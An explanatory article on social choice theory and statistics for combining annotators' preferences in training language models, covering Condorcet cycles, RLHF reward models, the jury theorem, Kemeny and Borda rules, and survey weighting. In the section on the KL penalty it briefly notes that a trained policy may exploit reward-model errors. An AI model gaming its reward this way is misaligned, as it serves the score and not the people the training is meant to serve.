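# Statistical Methods for Social Choice and Their Use in Aggregating Preferences for AI Systems

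## Votes, majorities and the training of language models

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine several people's preferences or judgements into one decision. Elections are its usual subject, but the same mathematics applies when a committee chooses a candidate, or when a company pays people to compare a language model's answers and trains the model on their preferences. Statistics is needed because voters are nearly always a sample of the people the decision affects, and because they make mistakes and see only some of the options.

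Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet proposed rival ways of counting votes in eighteenth-century France. Modern social choice theory began in the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Language model researchers took up the theory much later. After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use it to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. By June 2026 there was enough research for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

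### A profile and its majorities

An *alternative* is one of the options people compare. In an election, the alternatives are the candidates. For a language model, it is less obvious what they should be. Conitzer and colleagues consider every possible setting of the network's weights (which nobody could compare), every possible response to a prompt, and probability distributions over responses, since a language model answers partly at random. In practice, the alternatives are usually a few responses to one prompt. The people who compare them are called *annotators*, or voters in discussions of voting rules. A *profile* is the full list of everyone's rankings. When it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, the number of people who hold each one is enough.

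The following invented profile serves as the example throughout. A user asks a model whether assisted dying is ever right. Response A answers the question and adds a caution, response B sets out both sides, and response C declines to answer. One hundred annotators rank the three responses.

| Ranking, best to worst | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31 |
| B, A, C | 21 |
| B, C, A | 8 |
| C, A, B | 21 |
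| C, B, A | 19 |

Nobody holds the sixth possible order, A, C, B. A's support against B alone is the number of people who place A anywhere above B, and the same rule applies to the other pairs.

| Contest | Annotators in favour | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 31 (ABC) + 21 (CAB) | 52 | 48 |
| A over C | 31 (ABC) + 21 (BAC) | 52 | 48 |
| B over C | 31 (ABC) + 21 (BAC) + 8 (BCA) | 60 | 40 |

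A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. A is the Condorcet winner here, but only narrowly, and 27 of the 100 annotators ranked it last. If the annotators are a random sample from a large population, the standard error on a share of 52 per cent is about five percentage points, so a majority of the population could easily have the opposite preference.

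The table of majorities contains less information than the profile. If the 19 people who rank C, B, A and 19 of those who rank A, B, C change their rankings, 19 of them to B, A, C and the other 19 to C, A, B, the profile becomes ABC 12, BAC 40, BCA 8 and CAB 40, and the counts in all three pairwise contests stay the same. But the number of people who rank A first falls from 31 to 12, and the number who rank A last falls from 27 to 8. These two populations cannot be told apart from the pairwise counts alone. Most methods of training on human preferences have only pairwise counts, or a sparse sample of them.

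A Condorcet winner need not exist. If three of the 21 annotators who rank B, A, C in the original profile switch to B, C, A, then A still beats B by 52 to 48 and B still beats C by 60 to 40, but C now beats A by 51 to 49. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which a majority prefers another response to whichever one is chosen. The majority preferences are inconsistent even though each of the hundred annotators has a consistent ranking.

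If every ranking is equally likely and people choose independently, three voters ranking three alternatives produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 per cent, and the figure approaches 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows. Real electorates with few candidates show far fewer cycles. A language model, however, can produce any number of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with $n$ responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a long enough list of responses will almost certainly contain one. The proof first assumes that all rankings are equally likely and then relaxes that assumption. A cycle does not rule out a winner, since one response can beat all the others while those others form a cycle. How far the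 result applies to real annotators depends on how evenly their preferences are spread over the responses.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method for shaping a model's behaviour with such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began outside language. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes software agents that learned from a person's choices between short stretches of their behaviour instead of from a reward supplied by the environment. For language models, the standard reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. RLHF is now one of several methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on text, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces how this wider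 set of methods developed around it.

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model, $\pi_0$, is the starting model for the three steps that follow.

1. **Comparisons.** Annotators see a prompt and several responses and rank them. In the InstructGPT work they ranked between four and nine at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one sitting gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

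2. **A reward model.** This is a function $r(x, y)$, itself a neural network, that gives a single number to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs in which an annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice and falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. In this model, the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. The loss depends only on these differences, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

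3. **A policy.** The policy $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Starting from $\pi_0$, reinforcement learning adjusts it to score well on the reward model without drifting too far:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

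Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

The penalty is there mainly because the reward model, which learned from responses that resemble the starting model's output, is wrong in places. A policy trained to score well may exploit these errors, which is the usual reason given for the penalty (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) adds that the penalty keeps the policy's output varied. In that paper's experiments on writing style, the penalty also helped define the task, because the annotators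 judged only style and nothing else in the objective kept the text coherent and on topic.

The weight $\beta$ also affects how the trained model handles disagreement. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. (Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so their large $\beta$ is a small one here.) Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses, that the starting model produces them equally often, and that their scores differ by $\log(52/48) = 0.08$, the log odds of a 52 to 48 split. From the same votes, the trained model gives response A 52 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 69 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$, and 98 per cent with $\beta = 0.02$. A near-tie among annotators can thus become near-uniform behaviour because of a setting that developers usually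 regard as a way to keep training stable.

The method worked well by its own measure, which was annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3.

### Why one score per response is a vote

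Annotators disagree, but the reward model still gives each response a single score, so these steps aggregate preferences even though they don't look like an election. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so a 52 to 48 split would rarely be visible in the data for any single pair. The disagreement would instead be spread across individual judgments on thousands of prompts.

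Even with complete data, no three scores reproduce the table in the running example. For A and B alone, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = 0.52$, which puts A 0.08 above B. For B and C, at 60 to 40, the best difference is $\log(60/40) = 0.41$. Together these put A above C by 0.49, but the annotators split 52 to 48 on A and C, which requires a difference of only 0.08. The form of the loss determines how far the fitted scores depart from each pairwise result. If the majorities form a cycle, any set of scores must reverse at least one of them or treat it as a tie, because the differences $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$ add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

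*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) therefore treats RLHF as a form of voting in which the loss function is the voting rule. With the standard loss, under ideal conditions, the scores follow the Borda rule. Developers who choose a loss because it trains smoothly are also choosing how to resolve disagreement, and may not notice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes compressing differing judgements into one reward model as an implicit act of social choice.

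This description can be disputed because RLHF methods generally assume, as Conitzer and colleagues note, that there is a true reward which people report with some error. If so, combining their answers is estimation, much like averaging repeated measurements of a length, and nobody's values are overridden. The assumption is reasonable for a question such as which of two summaries is more accurate, and Halpern and colleagues grant that the methods have done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. It is much less plausible for the assisted-dying request. The 73 per cent figure cannot show whether the assumption holds, because careless annotators and annotators with different values could both produce it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no one can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target where a text bears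 mostly on a minority.

The comparison with voting also has technical limits. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score new responses to new prompts, on behalf of people who were not in its data. An election also ends with a result, whereas a reward model is used to train a policy. The policy is what ultimately matters, and it can go wrong even when the reward model has every property one could ask of a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues make both points. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites a further caution from Dai and Fleisig that the policy and the responses people are asked about both change during training. Theorems about elections therefore need checking before anyone applies them to a reward model.

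### Where votes enter

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists eight points at which the public could have a say in an AI system, from whether to build it to which sources it consults once in use. Most work so far concerns three kinds of vote.

**Comparisons of responses** serve as the votes in RLHF. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset, released by OpenAI, that is a real counterpart to the running example. The dataset pairs contested prompts with a crowd's preferences over responses and with written rubrics that make explicit the values behind those preferences, so one can see why people preferred a response as well as which one they preferred. Scores derived from the rubrics predicted human rankings outside the data used to derive them, although the team presents the method as a prototype.

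**Votes on written rules** collect people's views on principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gathered public preferences on Polis, an online platform for deliberation, turned them into a "constitution" of plain-language principles, and fine-tuned a model to follow it. The training method, Constitutional AI, also uses comparisons, but a language model makes them instead of people. The model receives some of the principles together with two responses, and its probability of picking each one becomes training data for a reward model. OpenAI used public input more loosely in *Collective alignment* (2025). It surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed.

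**Predicted votes on single cases** can be used to make decisions on which nobody has voted. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to dilemmas for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It uses 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 per person. The method learns a model of each voter's preferences over features such as the number and age of the victims, then merges these models into one. When a new dilemma arises, it uses the merged model to predict how the voters would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the prediction.

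Language models can now predict citizens' policy preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports on six models fine-tuned on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. The models captured preferences that party lines alone would miss, and adding their predictions to a random sample of citizens gave a more accurate picture of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. This is evidence that the predictions are useful in aggregate, but they could still be wrong about many of the individuals whose votes they fill in.

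## Deciding what the votes are evidence of

Votes can be evidence of a fact or of what the voters want. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) describes EteRNA, an online game whose players propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on which ones a laboratory should make. A vote for a design is a guess that it will fold into a stable shape, and the laboratory can check that guess. The hundred annotators who split 52 to 48 over the assisted-dying request may simply want different answers, rather than be guessing at a fact.

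Votes can be treated as noisy readings of one correct answer or as reports of preferences that really differ. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls the first view "rationalist" and the second "relativist". The founders of voting theory held the first, and most modern social choice theory takes the second. On the rationalist view, the losing side made a mistake, and with enough votes the mistakes should cancel out. If preferences really differ, nobody is mistaken, and more votes only measure the split more precisely.

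RLHF assumes a true reward, which is the first view. Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this assumption is wrong for alignment, where people can legitimately disagree.

### When the majority is right

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of voters each pick the correct option with probability $p$, independently of one another. The majority is then right with probability

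$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as voters join, and if $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0. This is because two extra voters can change the result only when the existing margin is a single vote, and in that case they turn a wrong majority into a right one $p/(1-p)$ times as often as they do the reverse.

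| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Right 60% on average, with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 80.0% |

The last column shows the effect of correlated errors. These voters are right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of the questions. On the remaining fifth, something such as a fluent false answer misleads most of them, and they are right only 20 per cent of the time. The majority's accuracy cannot exceed 80 per cent, however many voters there are. With 11 voters, the correlated errors lower the majority's accuracy by little more than one percentage point, so the problem is barely visible in a small panel.

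The theorem also gives the strength of the evidence in a particular vote. Young considers a vote of 55 to 45 among people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. If both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are $(0.6/0.4)^{55-45}$, or about 58 to 1. For voters this accurate, the odds depend only on the margin, so the 52 to 48 vote for response A over response B gives odds of $1.5^4$, about 5 to 1, the same as a unanimous vote of four people. By the same formula, if twelve such jurors all vote to convict, the odds that the defendant is guilty are $1.5^{12}$, about 130 to 1. Young puts the chance that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand, but that is the chance, $0.4^{12}$, that twelve jurors would all convict an innocent person.

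When voters differ in accuracy, the best rule weights each vote by $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$, where $p_i$ is that voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets 5.4 times the weight of someone right 60 per cent of the time. Developers could weight annotators this way, but they would need questions with known answers to estimate each annotator's accuracy.

The case is harder when only a minority is well informed, because $p$ is then below one half for the group as a whole. One remedy is to ask people to predict how others will vote, then pick the answer that gets more votes than they predicted. If people expect 20 per cent to choose an answer and 40 per cent do, those who chose it may know something the others don't. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini and Mandal, 2024) gives conditions under which a version of this method for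 rankings recovers the correct ranking. The method doesn't help with questions of values, where an unexpectedly large minority isn't evidence that the minority is right.

### The most likely ranking

With three or more alternatives, a noise model has to assign a probability to every ranking a voter might submit. The standard choice is the Mallows model. In this model a voter compares each pair of alternatives independently, gets each one right with probability $p > 1/2$, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. If $R$ is the correct ranking of $m$ alternatives, the probability that a voter submits the ranking $\sigma$ is

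$$P(\sigma \mid R) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p^{\,m(m-1)/2 \,-\, d(\sigma,R)}\,(1-p)^{\,d(\sigma,R)}.$$

Here $d(\sigma,R)$, the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every $R$. With three alternatives and $p = 0.6$, a voter submits the correct ranking 28 per cent of the time and its exact reverse 8 per cent of the time.

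To find the most likely ranking, multiply these probabilities over all $n$ voters. Let $s(R)$ be the number of pairwise votes that agree with $R$, out of $N = n\,m(m-1)/2$ in total. The product is proportional to

$$p^{\,s(R)}(1-p)^{\,N-s(R)}.$$

Each additional agreement multiplies this probability by $p/(1-p)$, which is greater than 1. So for any $p$ above 1/2, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. The Kemeny rule chooses this ranking. Condorcet worked out the case of three alternatives, and Young solved the general case two centuries later.

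The running example has 300 pairwise votes, three from each annotator. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the 52 votes for A over B, the 52 for A over C and the 60 for B over C.

| Ranking | Agreements |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 52 + 52 + 60 = 164 |
| B, A, C | 48 + 60 + 52 = 160 |
| B, C, A | 60 + 48 + 48 = 156 |
| A, C, B | 52 + 52 + 40 = 144 |
| C, A, B | 48 + 40 + 52 = 140 |
| C, B, A | 40 + 48 + 48 = 136 |

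A lead of four agreements makes ABC five times as likely as BAC if $p = 0.6$, but only 1.17 times as likely if $p = 0.51$. The rule also works when the majorities form a cycle. In the version of the profile where C beats A by 51 to 49, the most likely ranking is again ABC, with 161 agreements. It overrides the majority for C over A, which is the narrowest of the three.

### The most likely best response

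A developer often needs only the best response, and that is a different question. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that the winner of every pairwise contest is not always the alternative most likely to be best. Two rankings have A at the top, and the likelihood that A is best is the sum of the likelihoods of both. Writing $x = p/(1-p)$, the three likelihoods are proportional to

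$$\text{A: } x^{164}+x^{144}, \qquad \text{B: } x^{160}+x^{156}, \qquad \text{C: } x^{140}+x^{136}.$$

The most likely single ranking puts A first, but the second and third most likely put B first. To find where A and B are equally likely to be the best response, divide both sums by $x^{144}$ and set $y = x^4$. The condition becomes $y^5 + 1 = y^4 + y^3$, which factorises as $(y-1)(y+1)(y^3-y^2-1) = 0$. The only root above 1 is $y = 1.4656$, so $x = 1.1003$ and $p = 0.524$. B is more likely to be the best response below that accuracy, and A is more likely above it.

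| Pairwise accuracy $p$ | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 38.8% | 42.2% | 19.0% |
| 0.55 | 60.6% | 38.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.60 | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0.0% |

These percentages assume that all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. When $p$ is close to one half, $x^s$ is roughly $1 + s\log x$, so only the total number of agreements across the two rankings that put a response first matters. This total is 164 + 144 = 308 for A and 160 + 156 = 316 for B. Each total counts the votes for a response in its own contests twice and adds 100 from the contest between the other two. Comparing the totals is therefore the same as comparing the votes each response receives across all its contests, 104 for A and 108 for B, which is the Borda rule. Procaccia and colleagues prove the same for any number of alternatives when noise is high enough, and in their experiments the method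 also did well at more realistic noise levels.

The votes give an estimate for $p$ of 0.538, the value at which the Mallows model predicts 164 agreements with ABC. The standard error is about 0.026, so the threshold of 0.524 is well within the margin of error. At $p = 0.538$, A is best with probability 54 per cent and B with probability 44 per cent. Even someone sure that a correct answer exists and that annotators err according to this model would have little reason to prefer A to B.

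### Which voting rules are estimators

The Mallows model leads to the Kemeny rule. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm 2012, first presented in 2005) instead starts with common voting rules and looks for a noise model under which each rule picks the most likely correct outcome. It requires that votes be independent given the correct outcome, because otherwise every rule would have such a model, and that all voters' errors follow the same distribution.

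| Rule | Gives the most likely winner under some noise model | Gives the most likely ranking under some noise model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that award points by position, such as Borda and plurality | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | No | Yes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | No | No |

In their noise model for the Borda rule with three alternatives, a voter ranks the best alternative first, second or last with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Under that model the running example favours B over A by 16 to 1. For plurality, which counts only first places, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Response C comes first on 40 ballots and A on 31, so this model favours C over A by $2^9$, or 512, to 1. A wins under Mallows with $p = 0.6$, so each of the three responses is the most likely to be best under some noise model. Being a maximum likelihood estimator is therefore a reason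 to use a rule only once someone has checked that annotators make errors in the way its noise model assumes.

The negative results rest on a consistency argument. If an outcome is the most likely one given each of two groups' votes separately, it must also be the most likely given all the votes, because the likelihood of the combined votes is the product of the two groups' likelihoods. A rule that violates this condition for some kind of outcome, such as a winner or a ranking, cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator of it. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices, and it violates the condition for winners. Suppose 6 voters rank B, A, C, another 4 rank A, B, C and 3 rank C, A, B. C is eliminated first, its 3 ballots transfer to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6. In a second group with B and C exchanged,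 A beats C by 7 to 6. When the groups are combined, B and C have 9 first places each and A has 8, so A is eliminated first.

This counts against a rule only if there is a correct outcome to estimate. On the relativist view, a fair compromise for two groups together need not be the one that suited each group separately.

The number of votes an estimator needs depends on the rule and on how many alternatives each voter ranks. *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019) summarises a 2013 proof by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah that, under the Mallows model, the number of complete rankings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. The proof covers a class of rules that excludes those awarding points by position. If each voter orders a given pair correctly with probability $p$, a majority of $n$ voters gets it wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. Summing this bound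 over all pairs, with $p = 0.6$, gives a rough estimate that about 340 rankings are enough to order 10 alternatives correctly with 95 per cent probability, and about 810 are enough for 1,000.

But each voter must rank all 1,000. *Who is in Your Top Three?* also reports that if voters name only their top $K$, for a fixed $K$, the number of voters needed can grow exponentially with the number of alternatives. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) shows that if a fraction $\epsilon$ of votes are corrupt and each voter compares only a few of the $m$ alternatives, no method can keep its error below the order of $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$, however many people vote. RLHF annotators are closer to this second case, because they see a handful of responses at a time.

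### Telling noise from disagreement

**Repeat questions** are the most direct test of whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. They might all have had the same preferences and picked the wrong response in 16 per cent of comparisons, or they might have made no mistakes and been split 84 to 16 on every pair. Both give an agreement rate of $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.73$. If the same people were asked the same questions again, they would agree with their own earlier answers 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

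Results in between are also informative. Suppose that annotators slip at the same rate on every comparison and agree with themselves 90 per cent of the time. The share of pairs of people who would still disagree if nobody slipped, $D$, then satisfies

$$1 - 2D = \frac{2(0.73) - 1}{2(0.90) - 1} = 0.575,$$

which makes $D$ about 21 per cent. The second round has to come late enough that people don't remember their first answers. Repetition also can't detect a person who makes the same mistake twice.

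**Agreement within and between groups** is a second test. Suppose that two equally large groups split 80 to 20 in opposite directions. The pooled vote is 50 to 50 and looks like noise, but two members of the same group agree 68 per cent of the time and members of different groups only 32 per cent. If the votes differed only through independent errors, both figures would be 50 per cent. The groups have to be defined by something other than the votes, such as country or religion. A gap does not prove a difference in values, since one group may know more about the subject, and the absence of a gap may only mean that the real division is between groups nobody recorded.

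**The fit of the noise model** can be tested without new data. With the best-fitting $p$ of 0.538, the Mallows model predicts that about 18 of the 100 annotators will rank A, C, B, but none do. Over all six rankings, the chi-squared statistic is about 32 on four degrees of freedom, which is far too large to be chance. The annotators are therefore not making Mallows errors around one correct ranking, though they could be making errors of another kind. In long lists, large displacements suggest a poor fit. A bound in *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) implies that with $p = 0.6$ an item will land 20 or more places from its correct position in fewer than 2 rankings in 1,000. If many annotators rank other people's favourite near the bottom, they probably disagree with those people.

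**Reading the disagreements** is slower but often more informative. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, the study found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The team then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

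| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference, not mistakes. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the examples without asking the annotators, and their labels for the causes agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). Some of the causes also don't fit well as either preference or mistake. For example, two people who read an ambiguous request differently may want the same response to each reading, and a clarifying question from the model would satisfy both.

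Developers can also discard the evidence before anyone tests it. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to work from the individual annotations. They also found that standard reward models predicted similar score gaps for divisive pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed, so the trained model's scores don't show which pairs were divisive either.

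If the tests are inconclusive, designers can still choose a rule for its stability. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, randomly split the voters into two halves, apply each candidate rule to both, and choose the rule whose two results differ least. On rankings from known noise models, where a correct ranking existed, this procedure picked the maximum likelihood rule when it could. The procedure is attractive for alignment because it doesn't need a correct answer. But a rule can be stable because it overrides the same minority in both halves.

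### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think that developers should not aim at people's preferences at all. The best-known theoretical case for aiming at them is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the premises. People find some options impossible to compare, and their preferences change over time, sometimes in response to pressure or addiction. Comparing the strength of two people's preferences also needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't supply.

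Their more practical objection is that annotators mostly don't report preferences. An annotator who marks the more helpful of two responses is judging it against a standard of helpfulness, and may have no personal stake in the answer. Confusing preferences with judgments leads to bad decisions. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that is little evidence that a model should write them. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic remark, counting their votes equally will train a model to make it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

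Part of the reply comes from the same paper, which accepts that a single score is reasonable in narrow settings such as travel planning or maths homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another. It also says that RLHF, as developers use it, already treats judgements as data about standards like harmlessness. If so, votes are noisy readings of those standards, and the jury theorem applies. But on harmful remarks that most annotators miss, $p$ is below one half, so hiring more of the same annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The paper also suggests giving more say to the people most directly affected, who tend to know more about the harm, and on this view the justification is the same as for giving accurate voters more weight.

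The other reply is that people disagree about standards too. If negotiation doesn't end in unanimity, someone still has to decide whose objections count and how many are enough, so the aggregation problem remains, but over rules instead of responses. I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't address the point that when an annotator has to choose between two incomparable responses, the resulting vote is neither a misreading nor a preference.

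The objection also changes what developers should ask annotators. The same person can vote differently when asked "Which response would you like?" than when asked "Which response should an assistant give?" If a dataset doesn't record which question its annotators answered, their votes can't be treated as evidence of either what they would like or what they think an assistant should do.

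## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask them

The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording of the question. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's model Claude were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. A developer who asks only experts or Claude users how cautious a model should be may well get a different answer from one who asks the public.

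### Whose votes should count

The candidates include a model's users, the citizens of the places where it operates, the people its answers affect, and experts. If a question has a correct answer, the jury theorem supports asking the people who are right most often, so doctors should judge an answer about drug doses. But medical training doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide whether assisted dying is right. Users know the model best, but if a user asks it to write about a neighbour, the text affects the neighbour too. Citizens are the natural choice for a rule that will apply to everybody, although many of them will have little experience of the cases it covers.

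Researchers often ask whoever is easiest to reach. Users leave conversation logs and public posts, and Dai has used posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT to study what they care about. These records show people using a model for their own purposes, but not why they used it or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask about both in a paid study, but the answers then depend on who accepts the work. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to 10 dollars an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Researchers can also let anyone file a report, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, but not how common they are.

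The PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt at representative feedback. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, rating the responses as they went. The team recruited census-representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, and linked every rating to the participant's profile, so other researchers can reweight the data or look for disagreement between groups. But an even split would give only 20 participants per country, so the dataset can't show what people in most of those countries think.

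Later projects include OpenAI's worldwide survey. Halpern and colleagues cite PRISM-X (2026), a successor to PRISM that experiments with personalised fine-tuning using both human and simulated users. The AI Observatory, a new project that Dai describes, combines publicly available transcripts of real conversations. The collection gives researchers more data about users but doesn't make the data representative.

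### Samples, quotas and weights

A sampling frame is the list of people a researcher can select from, such as a register of addresses. In a probability sample, everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so the researcher can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the list. People who aren't on the list can't be selected, and an annotation platform's list contains only people who signed up to do paid tasks online.

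Quotas fix in advance how many people of each age, sex or region to recruit. The sample then resembles the population in those respects, but within each quota the researcher still takes whoever volunteers. Weighting makes a similar correction after people have answered. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Weighting can reverse a majority. Suppose that 70 of the 100 annotators who split 52 to 48 for response A over response B are under 40, while only half the population is.

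| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Prefer A to B | 42 (60%) | 10 (33%) | 52 |
| Weight of each annotator | 0.71 | 1.67 | |
| Weighted votes for A | 30.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 |

B now wins by about 53 to 47. A keeps its majority only if people under 40 make up more than 62.5 per cent of the population. The model's users might meet that condition even if the country's adults don't, so the developer has to choose the population before calculating the weights. Weighting also makes the result less precise. Because the 30 older annotators now carry half the total weight, the 100 answers are worth only about 84 from an unweighted sample. Both majorities are well within the sampling error. Dai advises against reading polls to more than one significant figure, and by that standard both results are ties.

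Weighting becomes impractical when there are many groups. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education and 50 states make 3,000 groups, so a survey of 1,500 people leaves at least half of them empty. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, is the usual remedy. The regression predicts people's answers from their characteristics and pulls the estimate for each small group towards the prediction. In a simplified version, the estimated share of group $j$ that prefers A is

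$$\hat p_j = \frac{n_j\,\bar y_j + k\,m_j}{n_j + k}.$$

Here $\bar y_j$ is the share among the $n_j$ people surveyed in the group, and $m_j$ is the regression's prediction. The constant $k$ is larger when groups tend to stay close to their predictions. With $k = 10$ and a prediction of 45 per cent, a group of two people who both prefer A gets an estimate of 54 per cent instead of 100. A group of 200 people, 60 per cent of whom prefer A, gets 59 per cent. Poststratification then averages these estimates using the number of people $N_j$ that each group has in the population:

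$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat p_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

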